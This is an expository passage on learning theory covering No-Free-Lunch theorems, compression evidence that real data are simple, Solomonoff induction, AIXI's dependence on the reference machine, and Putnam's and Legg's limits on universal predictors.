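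Goldblum and colleagues made this calculation for two real collections of data. They used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. The probability that a file picked at random from all files of the original length would compress this much is less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. Some of the reduction is possible because English text uses only a few of the characters a computer can store. The order of the text also matters, since a shuffled copy compressed only to 837 megabytes. Recordings of people reading aloud compressed to 8.36 gigabytes, and a shuffled copy compressed to 9.69 gigabytes.

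This is overwhelming evidence against equal weights for anyone open to an alternative. Someone certain that all sequences are equally likely would still give even odds on the next symbol after a million ones. But if someone else gives a weight of just 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that the sequence is all ones, and the rest to fair coin flips, then after 1,000 ones the first hypothesis is about 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the second.

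### Labels that a network can compress

The theorem for learning is about the labels, which could have no structure even if the photographs had plenty. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used trained networks to compress the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same 50,000 images, in ten equally common categories. Sending the labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. The sender could instead send a compressed network, the code to run it, and the labels encoded using the network's probabilities. The encoded labels take about as many bits as the network's total log loss. If the network and code take 60,000 bits and the loss is one bit per image, the total is 110,000 bits, a saving of 56,000.

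They achieved large savings on the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on most of the data tables they tried. They first made all categories in the tables equally common, so that a network could save nothing by always guessing the most common one.

The same reasoning gives a new version of the No-Free-Lunch theorem. If the labels are random and there are enough of them, almost certainly no network with a description much shorter than the list of labels can do noticeably better than chance, even on its training examples. A large network can memorise random labels, but its description then needs roughly as many bits as the labels. This version applies to nearly every random dataset individually, whereas the original theorem compares averages.

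Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like. Their sample may also be biased, because researchers have little reason to publish a dataset on which every method fails.

### How much a simplicity prior helps a learner

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, worked out what a learner gains if simpler functions are more probable, as in Solomonoff induction. Suppose the learner has to answer yes-or-no questions and has seen the answers for all but a few inputs. If every answer so far was "yes", it answers "yes" for the rest. The function that is always "yes" has a short program however many inputs there are. A function with a few exceptions among the unseen inputs needs a longer program as the number of inputs grows, because the program has to specify where the exceptions are. With any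 other training data, the learner can at least match chance on average.

Its average error is therefore below 50%, but perhaps only slightly. If the function that is always "yes" has a weight of 1/1,024, this argument guarantees an average error of at most about 49.95%. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

They get a much stronger result for a learner that always chooses the simplest function consistent with its training data. When the training examples are a small, random share of all the inputs, and the inputs themselves are easy to describe, its error rate on the rest is at most about

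2 × (complexity of the true function in bits) / (number of training examples)

With a 500-bit function and 100,000 examples, that is 1%. Constants of a few hundred bits, which depend on the reference machine, could double that figure.

The proof uses the fact that a random choice of training examples cannot be compressed:

1. The learner makes no mistakes on its training examples, so every input on which it is wrong must lie outside the training set.
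2. Someone who knew both the true function and the learner's function could find all these inputs and would have a shorter way to describe which examples were in the training set.
3. The saving cannot exceed the cost of describing the two functions. Neither is more complex than the true function, because the learner picked the simplest one that fitted. This is where the 2 in the formula comes from.

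The bound applies to every function, with no assumption about which functions are likely, but for a patternless function it is above 100% and therefore useless. Like Solomonoff induction, the learner is incomputable.

The random choice of examples is essential. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, where the correct answer is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings finds that the answer is always 0, concludes that it always will be, and gets all of the other eight wrong. If coin flips decide which strings it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. (With strings this short, the reference machine could affect the result, so the example is only an illustration.)

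### Why search gains less

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave simpler functions more weight in the theorem for search. A program of fixed length can describe a function that is 1 at the first point and 0 everywhere else, however many points there are. Moving the 1 can make the function harder to describe, because some positions in a list of a million take at least 19 bits to describe. With enough points, two such functions will therefore have different probabilities even though they are shuffled versions of each other. This violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie, so some search methods do better than others. Everitt and colleagues show that this also holds for the measure most people care about, the average number of tests needed to find the highest value.

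They then show that the gain is limited. A function with a single 1 is a needle in a haystack, because a search gets no hint of where the 1 is until it finds it. Yet these functions are simple. With a million points, a program needs about 20 bits to state the needle's position, whereas a random yes-or-no function needs about a million bits. Together, the needle functions have at least a fixed share of the total weight, however many points there are. If that share is one in a thousand, spread evenly over the positions, every method needs on average at least 500 tests for a million points and 500,000 for a billion.

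The average number of tests therefore grows in proportion to the number of points, even for incomputable methods, and no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor. That factor could still be enormous. For a 100-bit search program, one bound guarantees only that the search will test at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the points.

Prediction is easier than search on these functions. A predictor that always outputs 0 is wrong about only one point in a million, but the searcher has to find that point. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone does not determine how hard a function is to search, and they do not yet know what should replace it.

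### One bias for many kinds of data

Incomputable learners can show only what is possible in principle. Goldblum and colleagues also tested real networks, starting with convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image. They replaced the images with tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks, and turned each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the networks' main assumption about images did not hold for the tables.

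The networks still predicted new rows well. To find out why, Goldblum and colleagues used a bound that depends on how far a network can be compressed. With probability 1 − δ, its error on new rows exceeds its error on n training rows by at most

√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the length in bits of its self-delimiting description. With 100,000 rows and 99% confidence, the difference is at most about 6 percentage points for a network of 1,000 bits and 17 for one of 8,000. The bounds came close to the errors they measured, so a preference for simple solutions could account for most of the networks' success. Methods designed for tables might still do better.

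They also found that a preference for simplicity can replace a choice between large and small networks. GoogLeNet, a small network, did better on the two CIFAR datasets, while ViT, a larger one, did better on the much bigger ImageNet. They combined the two networks and added a penalty for relying on ViT.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% correct | 75.2% | 69.8% |
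| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and came within about three points of it on the third.

### Simplicity in language models

Goldblum and colleagues next tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences of numbers. They generated sequences from small formulas using only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the probability of a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, assigned simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did.

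GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, whose adjustable numbers were still random. They generated 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 with each version and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
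|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.4 |
| Untrained GPT-2, all three sizes | 98.0 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.8 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.4 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.3 |

With so many sequences, the difference between coin flips and the untrained models is almost certainly real, but it is about 1% or less of the difference that training made. However, even a strong preference can produce only a small difference in the average. If one sequence in 270 consisted of a single repeated symbol, that would be enough to explain the untrained models' result, and coin flips would produce such a sequence less than once in 10²⁹ tries. In a separate test with ten-symbol sequences, the untrained models exponentially favoured simple sequences.

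Not every untrained network has this bias. Teney (2024) reports in *Neural Redshift* that the bias depends on components such as ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input), residual connections (which carry a layer's input past it) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals). Engineers therefore supply part of the bias when they design the network.

Ebtekar and colleagues point to one way this can happen. Buzaglo and others proved in 2024 that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. This fits findings from 2023 and 2026 that networks found by random search, without gradient descent, can also do well on new data. A narrow network is similar to a short program but not the same, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the bias extends to all short programs.

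### Training on random programs

Engineers can also try to teach a network a simplicity bias directly. Ebtekar and colleagues describe how Grau-Moya and others (2024) trained a network on the output of random programs with limited running time, using no data from the real world. The aim was for the network to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences without further training. In 2026, Cowsik and others extended the method with a generator of random programs that evolves alongside the network. That year, Shaw and others trained a network to approximate minimum description length, a related principle that favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

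Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the No-Free-Lunch theorem still applies to a network trained this way, even though the training puts Solomonoff's prior into the data. The network could fit every training sequence and then behave in any way on a new one. These networks do well on new sequences, so their success must come partly from a bias they had before training.

### Justifying a method relative to its model

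Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that machine learning needs a general assumption about the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical mistake. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor and an astronomer, for example, can rely on different assumptions.

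Users can likewise give a model-dependent algorithm a different model for each problem. Suppose the model is a set of N possible rules, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n training examples. On average, its error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln N / 2n). With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this limit is about 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes has an average error rate within the same limit of the worst rule's.

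A similar guarantee distinguishes cross-validation from anti-cross-validation. If a scientist trains m methods on half of n examples and keeps the one that does best on the other half, her expected error is at most √(ln m / n) higher than the best method's. For 100 methods and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.1 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that does worst on the other half, so its error ends up near the worst method's.

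These guarantees are compatible with the No-Free-Lunch theorem. If the labels are random and there are vastly more possible inputs than examples, all million rules are wrong about half the time. The guarantee still holds, but it hardly matters which rule the algorithm picks, because the best is barely better than the worst.

Sterkenburg (2024) uses guarantees of this kind to defend simplicity in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. A simpler set of rules has a better guarantee, but only relative to the best rule in the set, so a scientist should not choose a set so simple that it leaves out every rule she thinks might work. In the earlier 19-value example, a learner using the large set of cubics would need twice as many examples to get the same guarantee as a learner using straight lines. But the small set of tailored cubics has exactly the same guarantee as the lines.

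The reply also fits deep learning less well than some other methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the method is harder to separate from the model there, since no one writes down a clear set of assumptions for the network to use. The reply is therefore less useful for explaining today's most capable AI systems.

### What neither reply can justify

Both replies rely on a link between the examples a learner has seen and the cases it will face. The guarantees that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite assume that the examples and the later cases are drawn independently from the same source. If a bank trains a program on loans from good years and then uses it in a recession, the guarantees no longer apply. Lattimore and Hutter's result requires training examples chosen at random from all the cases, but people can take examples only from the past, like the learner that saw only the first eight strings.

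Knowing that a sequence is compressible doesn't solve this problem either. A sequence of two million zeros is very simple. A million zeros followed by a million coin flips is much less simple, but it still compresses to about half its length. Both are far more compressible than a typical random sequence, but someone who has seen only the first half can't tell them apart.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a user must still justify her choice of model, and that her justification will rest on further assumptions. They conclude that the No-Free-Lunch theorems don't make Hume's problem of induction any worse, but that anyone who wants a complete justification still faces it.

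Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar objection to Goldblum and colleagues. They agree that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks favor simplicity, but they argue that the past success of this preference can't justify it, for the reason Hume gave. They also ask by what measure the data are simple. Goldblum and colleagues measured simplicity using Python programs, arithmetic formulas and repeated blocks, and a sequence that is simple by one of these measures can be complex by another.

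## Who decides what counts as simple

Solomonoff induction, AIXI, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence all give more weight to shorter programs. But a program's length depends on the reference machine, and anyone can design a machine on which a strange hypothesis has a very short program. This is the most serious objection to a formula for intelligence built on simplicity, because choosing the machine seems to bring back the arbitrary bias that the formula was supposed to replace.

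### The invariance theorem and its constant

Defenders of the formula usually answer with the invariance theorem. For any two suitable reference machines, U and V, there is a number c such that for every string x

|Kᵤ(x) − Kᵥ(x)| ≤ c

where Kᵤ and Kᵥ are the Kolmogorov complexities measured on the two machines. Since a program for one machine will run on the other with an interpreter in front of it, c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

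*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to the programming languages LISP and Python. If an interpreter for each language can be written in the other in at most a million bits, no string can be more than a million bits simpler in one language than in the other. The word "suitable" rules out some machines that can run every program. For example, a machine that needs every bit typed twice would double all lengths instead of adding a constant.

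If c is a million bits, it hardly matters for a string whose shortest program takes a billion, but the theorem allows the two machines to disagree completely about a string of a thousand bits. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that c can be arbitrarily large, and that the theorem gives no information about how soon two machines will start to agree.

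Suppose U is an ordinary machine and V is a copy of U, except that V first checks the first bit of each program. If the bit is 1, V prints a hundred ones and then zeros forever. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program as U would. Suppose also that the programs on U that begin by printing a hundred ones have a combined weight of 1/1,000, and that nearly all of this weight belongs to programs that go on printing ones. After seeing a hundred ones, a forecaster who uses U expects another. On V, the same programs have a combined weight of only 1/2,000, while the one-bit program that switches to zeros has a weight of 1/2. A forecaster who uses V therefore thinks a zero is about 1,000 times as likely as a one.

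If another one comes, she drops the one-bit program, and from then on her predictions are the same as on U. Her total log loss is only slightly higher:

| Machine | Loss on the first 100 ones | Loss on the next one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | About 10 bits | Almost none | About 10 bits |
| V | About 1 bit | About 10 bits | About 11 bits |

On any sequence, V loses at most one bit more than U. In this sense, a bad choice of machine does little harm to Solomonoff induction. But a designer could have put the switch after a million ones, or after any other finite data, and chosen any continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for short data, someone can always find a machine that makes the prediction they want.

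Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. If someone first picks two machines and then looks at longer and longer sequences, the complexities per symbol measured by the two machines converge. If the sequence comes first and the machines second, the difference "can be literally anything". Anyone making a prediction is in the second position, because they already have finite data when they choose how to measure simplicity.

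The constant c also matters for neural networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a guarantee for such a network keeps its form under a different reference machine, but its constants can grow exponentially with c. A hypothesis can have up to 4^c times as much weight on one machine as on the other, or about 10⁶⁰ times as much if c is just 100 bits.

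### Bad machines for AIXI

AIXI lacks even this limited protection. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two reference machines that ruin AIXI's performance. The results carry some weight because Hutter invented AIXI.

One machine makes AIXI indifferent between all its possible actions. Suppose AIXI runs for m cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on this machine must begin with m arbitrary bits, which act as a hidden key. The machine swaps the two actions in every cycle where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so each action is equally likely to have either effect, and every way of behaving has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than m bits.

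The other machine gives AIXI the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier. Leike and Hutter's construction can make AIXI follow any computable *policy*, or complete rule for choosing actions. The machine gives about 99% of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. The other 1% goes to AIXI's usual mixture of environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if deviating earned the maximum reward in every other environment, its expected reward would be only about 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it expects the policy to earn less than that.

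Experience never corrects this belief, because the two possibilities predict the same observations for an agent that obeys. The weights stay at 99 to 1 however long it runs. The forecaster in the earlier example learned from her mistake because the next symbol arrived whatever she had predicted, but AIXI never finds out what would have happened if it had disobeyed.

Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit. If the policy predicts every third bit correctly, AIXI sticks to that policy and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2. AIXI succeeds at this task if it plans only one step ahead, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

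### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull the left lever. A designer can choose a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world where pulling the left lever first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. When the measure uses this machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that for some machines, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score.

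Hutter's other guarantee, that no policy does at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere, is called *Pareto optimality*. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. Take an agent that always does nothing, and a rival that earns more than it somewhere:

1. There must be some history after which the rival acts and the idle agent does not.
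2. Build an environment that first reproduces this history. It then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that moment, and 0 forever to any other agent.
3. This environment is computable, because a program for it only has to store a finite history and one action. The idle agent does better there, so the rival does not do at least as well everywhere.

The proof doesn't depend on the first agent being idle, so it works for any policy. This guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing.

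Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to AIXI exploring too little to correct its original biases. Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever reference machine is used. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, since its poor results are then the best available. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

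### Hibbard's finite result

Seven years earlier, Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) had raised a similar objection to Legg and Hutter's measure. It describes a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces one chosen environment, which therefore gets a weight of one half. Programs for every other environment have to start with a long run of zeros, so their combined weight can be less than a thousandth, or as small as the designer likes. If the chosen environment is noughts and crosses, the measure in effect tests only how well an agent plays that game.

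He then considers what happens without a preference for any environment. In his finite version, an environment is a table that lists the next state, what the agent observes and the reward for each state of the world and each action. All tables with the same number of states have equal weight, and no environment returns to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the unweighted average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, that score is 0.5.

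The proof pairs tables that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, because it has seen nothing different. Over all the tables, each reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does. States must never repeat, because an agent that could return to a state might remember which action gave a high reward there. Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition, since the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly.

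This extends the No-Free-Lunch theorem from learners and searches to agents that act, and shows that the differences between agents' scores come from the weighting. The two kinds of weighting coincide in Leike and Hutter's machine with the hidden key, which nominally favours short programs but gives every policy the same score for a finite lifetime.

Hibbard questions the preference for short programs as well. It makes sense when a predictor is looking for a program that explains its data. In an intelligence test, however, the programs are the environments that pose the problems, and harder problems should arguably count for more. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on their length and built-in arithmetic, so that similar actions tend to have similar results. This would make a more sensible test, but only because Hibbard used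 his knowledge of the physical world to design it.

### The search for a neutral machine

The objection would be much weaker if one universal machine were clearly more natural than the rest. Markus Müller looked for such a machine in 2010. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a higher probability of moving to a machine that has a short interpreter on the current one. The share of time spent on each machine would have provided a natural set of weights if it had settled to a fixed value, but Müller proved that it never does.

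Hutter had suggested accepting only machines that have a short interpreter on some standard machine, and perhaps also requiring that the standard machine have a short interpreter on them. This does not exclude the machine that makes AIXI obey a policy. With the 99% weighting, the standard machine's programs need only about seven more bits to run on that machine, and its own interpreter on the standard machine is short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter note that someone also has to choose the standard machine.

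Averaging over all machines does not avoid the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor that weights every universal machine and updates the weights as data arrive. He proves that any such predictor is an ordinary Solomonoff predictor on some machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) is more cautious and counts only the predictions that hold for every universal machine. For example, as a run of ones gets longer, the probability that the next digit is also a one approaches certainty. This is true on V too, but only in the limit. For any particular run, such as the first hundred ones, some universal machine predicts a zero next.

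### Why Solomonoff induction does not justify Occam's razor

Some of Solomonoff's followers think his theory gives Occam's razor a mathematical foundation. They argue that his predictor favours simple hypotheses and provably learns every computable pattern, so favouring simplicity must be a good way to learn. Sterkenburg replies that the predictor's ability to learn these patterns does not depend on its preference for simplicity.

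The proof that a mixture learns requires only that every predictor on the list have a positive weight. A forecaster could give half the weight to a 10,000-bit program, a quarter to a 300-bit one, and divide the rest among the other programs in an order unrelated to length. Her regret against each predictor would still have a fixed limit, and she would eventually learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg adds that the same predictors can be written in several mathematically equivalent ways, some of which show no link between probability and short descriptions.

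He also argues that "prefers simple hypotheses" means little unless someone specifies the language used to describe them. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code in which more likely things have shorter descriptions. A predictor that strongly expected a hundred ones followed by zeros would count as favouring simplicity in a language with a short name for that sequence.

A defender could answer that the limits on regret, though all finite, differ in size. Regret relative to a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand is at most about 10 bits, while regret relative to one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ may reach 1,000 bits, so the weights matter a great deal when data is limited. This is true, but it only helps if the hypotheses with large weights predict well, and the theory gives no reason to expect that of short programs on any particular machine.

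Sterkenburg is equally doubtful about using the theory as an ideal for engineers to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine, because someone could design a universal machine that runs only that method within the allowed time. No computable method is guaranteed to learn all computable patterns, and that guarantee was the reason for admiring the ideal. He says little remains beyond the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice required so much math.

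Sterkenburg makes the same point about a 2025 finding by Mingard and others that some neural networks with random weights favour functions that a common compression method can shorten. He finds this interesting as a fact about one bias and one kind of compression, but he does not think the finding becomes more informative if researchers call that bias an approximation of "the" universal preference for simplicity.

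### Simplicity relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that "simplicity" can describe any preference. They propose to favour predictors that are *accessible*, an idea they take from Schurz. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it given all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's *information vantage point*.

How short a description of *Hamlet* can be depends on what a person already has or knows. Someone with no other information has to write out the whole play. Someone with a decompression program can use a shorter file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command to download the play. For someone who knows it by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. But no short command can fetch next year's sports results for anyone.

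To make this precise, they give the reference machine a second input, q, which programs can read. It might hold a copy of the learner's files and the whole World Wide Web. Their predictor is Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, except that every program can now look things up in q. They prove that its regret against any rival has the following limit:

L(M^q, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant

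| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The data, which may be any finite sequence of bits |
| q | The information available to the learner |
| M^q | Solomonoff's mixture, with programs that can read q |
| p, μₚ | The rival's code, and the predictor it defines |
| L | Total log loss |
| MI^q(p : x) | The information that p holds about x beyond what is in q, equal to log [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)], where M^(p,q) can read both p and q |

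A rival can beat the learner by at most the number of bits of information about the data that the rival's code already contains, beyond what the learner could look up. The constant depends only on the reference machine.

The proof is short. If the learner could read both q and the rival's code, one of the programs in its mixture would run that code, so the learner would do about as well as the rival. The rival's lead over the actual learner is therefore at most what the learner would gain by reading the code, and MI is defined as this gain.

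Suppose the data are a million coin flips. A rival whose code contains the results wins by about a million bits, which is also how much information its code holds about the data. A rival whose code instead contains a million flips of a different coin has almost no lead, because its code is just as long but holds almost no information about the data. The usual limit for a mixture depends on the length of the rival's program, so it would have allowed either rival to win by a million bits.

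Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that nobody can create such information from nothing. If an engineer writes a 200-bit program that reads q, flips coins and produces a predictor, the predictor's code will hold, on average, at most about 200 bits of information about the data beyond what q contains. The chance that it holds 20 bits more than that by luck is about one in a million. If every physical process is computable, as they assume, the same limit applies to the engineer's thinking.

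### What the reply achieves

With this reply, the theory guarantees that no rival the learner could realistically have used would have done much better. It does not guarantee that the learner's predictions will be right, because the world might not follow any pattern the learner can find. Ebtekar and colleagues think no stronger guarantee is possible, given the No-Free-Lunch theorems, and for prediction it is a good answer to the worry about strange machines. A learner who has never come across V has no short way to refer to it. If the learner has access to a better computer than the reference machine, q already contains that computer's description.

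The original reference machine still affects the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a machine that is physically easy to build and keeps the constants small, but this would be a convention. They also acknowledge that for any finite q, their predictor is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different reference machine that has q built in. The reply therefore still requires choosing a machine, but it gives a reason to choose one that contains what the learner already has.

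The theorem covers only log loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, there are sequences on which the learner gets every bit wrong, while either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" is right at least half the time. The theorem also doesn't repair AIXI. An agent on the machine that enforces a policy predicts everything it sees almost as well as any other agent, so its regret is small. It is wrong about actions it never takes, and log loss on its observations can't measure that error.

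How the learner stores its information also matters. Rathmanner and Hutter earlier suggested putting all prior knowledge at the start of the data, so that the learner treats it as experience. After a long enough run of zeros, such a learner predicts another zero with near certainty. If the zeros are in q instead, the learner can look them up but has not yet drawn any conclusion from them, so it still gives a one substantial probability. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the first method is better for keeping total loss low over a lifetime, while the second gives a separate guarantee for each new task.

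### Whether the formula is still short

The formula for the predictor fits on one line if q is left unspecified, just as Maxwell's equations leave out the layout of a chip. But nobody can compute a prediction until q is specified, and for a modern learner q would contain an enormous amount of information. The compressed Amazon reviews that Goldblum and colleagues measured take up over three billion bits, and they are a tiny part of the web.

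Some of this material could in principle be left out. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that engineers wrote today's AI software by reasoning from older knowledge, so a learner with unlimited computing power could rediscover much of it from the information available in 1960. They speculate that Plato could have found the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But he could not have worked out later politics and art, or the findings of modern telescopes, however much computing power he had. They leave open how much of the transformer's design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is a historical accident.

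The formula therefore remains a short statement of the goal if q counts as something the learner receives from outside, though it is not a short description of a learner that predicts well from the start. Emptying q makes the whole description short again, but also weakens the guarantee against specialists with a lot of background knowledge again.

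## Why a predictor that can learn everything must be long

Solomonoff induction is incomputable, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor misses some computable pattern. This leaves open whether a short program could be nearly as general as Solomonoff induction. Legg (2006) used Putnam's argument in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to work out how long a predictor must be to learn every pattern up to a given complexity.

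### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a logic of induction that would fix how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. Putnam pointed out that such a logic would amount to a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. As Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains, he set two requirements for it. The machine must eventually catch on to any computable pattern, and it must itself be computable. A diagonal argument shows that no machine can meet both:

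1. Take any computable predictor. Before it has seen any data, ask it for the probabilities of 0 and 1, and write down whichever it considers less likely. If they are equal, write 0.
2. Show the predictor that symbol, ask about the next one, and again write down the less likely symbol.
3. Continue in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and, at each step, outputting the symbol given the lower probability. Yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

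For example, suppose a predictor counts how often each symbol has occurred, adds one to each count, and uses the results as its odds. It starts with even odds, and the tie goes to 0, so the sequence begins with 0. The predictor now gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 1, the less likely one. The counts are then equal and the same two steps repeat, which produces 010101… The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, while the simple rule "alternate" loses nothing, so the predictor's regret relative to that rule grows without limit.

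A program may be unable to determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2 or very slightly more. Legg notes that this doesn't matter, because the program can estimate the probability to any desired precision and choose the symbol that looks less likely. The predictor will still do no better than random guessing, or hardly any better.

### Ways around the argument

Carnap responded by limiting the patterns a predictor must learn. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he himself would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam thought this too narrow because scientists could discover the prime-number pattern, so a machine meant to capture their reasoning should discover it too.

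Putnam believed the argument did not apply to his own method. Scientists add hypotheses to a list over time, and the method always predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it, because the data will contradict every false one ahead of it.

Sterkenburg objects, as Kevin Kelly and others had before him, that the list comes from outside the method. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, because that would require determining which programs keep producing output. If a program generates the list, some hypotheses are missing. If Putnam may use a list that no program could generate, Carnap should be allowed one too. The objection seems right, and it means Putnam's argument applies to his own method as much as to Carnap's.

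The argument also requires a sequence with no end. Over a fixed number of symbols, a table could give a nearly ideal prediction for every possible history, and every finite table is computable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) uses such tables to obtain a separate computable predictor for each horizon. But a table for 100 binary symbols would need about 10³⁰ entries. No single program could fill in the tables for every horizon, because that program would be the predictor that Putnam ruled out.

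### Legg's length bound

Legg restricts only the length of predictors and allows them unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor counts as *learning* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. To keep the proofs simple, Legg has each predictor guess 0 or 1 instead of giving probabilities.

A short predictor can learn some complex sequences. A million coin flips followed by zeros forever almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but "always guess 0" learns it after roughly half a million mistakes. Another short program can learn any sequence that repeats a block forever, however complicated the block. These examples don't show that a short program could learn all sequences up to some high complexity.

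Putnam's construction rules this out. The program for the sequence that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor's own program and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. If these instructions take 50 bits, a 900-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 950 bits. In general, if a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) ≥ n − c

where c depends only on the reference machine. Solomonoff's definition can be short because no one has to be able to run it. The bound applies to anything that a computer can run, including the part of an agent that predicts its rewards.

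So far, each short predictor might fail on a different sequence. Legg also proves that one sequence can defeat all of them at once. Imagine a program that follows whichever predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far, and a sequence that always does the opposite of what this program guesses. Suppose there are only three predictors:

- A always guesses 0.
- B always guesses 1.
- C guesses the opposite of the last symbol, and starts with 1.

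If the program settles ties in alphabetical order, the sequence is 1001100110… Whenever one predictor has made fewer mistakes than the others, the next bit is the opposite of its prediction, so all three keep making mistakes forever. The same method, applied to every predictor shorter than n bits, gives a sequence that none of them can learn and whose complexity is only slightly more than n.

### What the extra bits contain

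Legg shows that the bound is nearly tight. For every n, a predictor of length at most about n + 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant can learn all sequences of complexity up to n. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits plus the constant.

Nearly all of these bits encode h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print symbols forever. After seeing k symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. It then looks for one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol.

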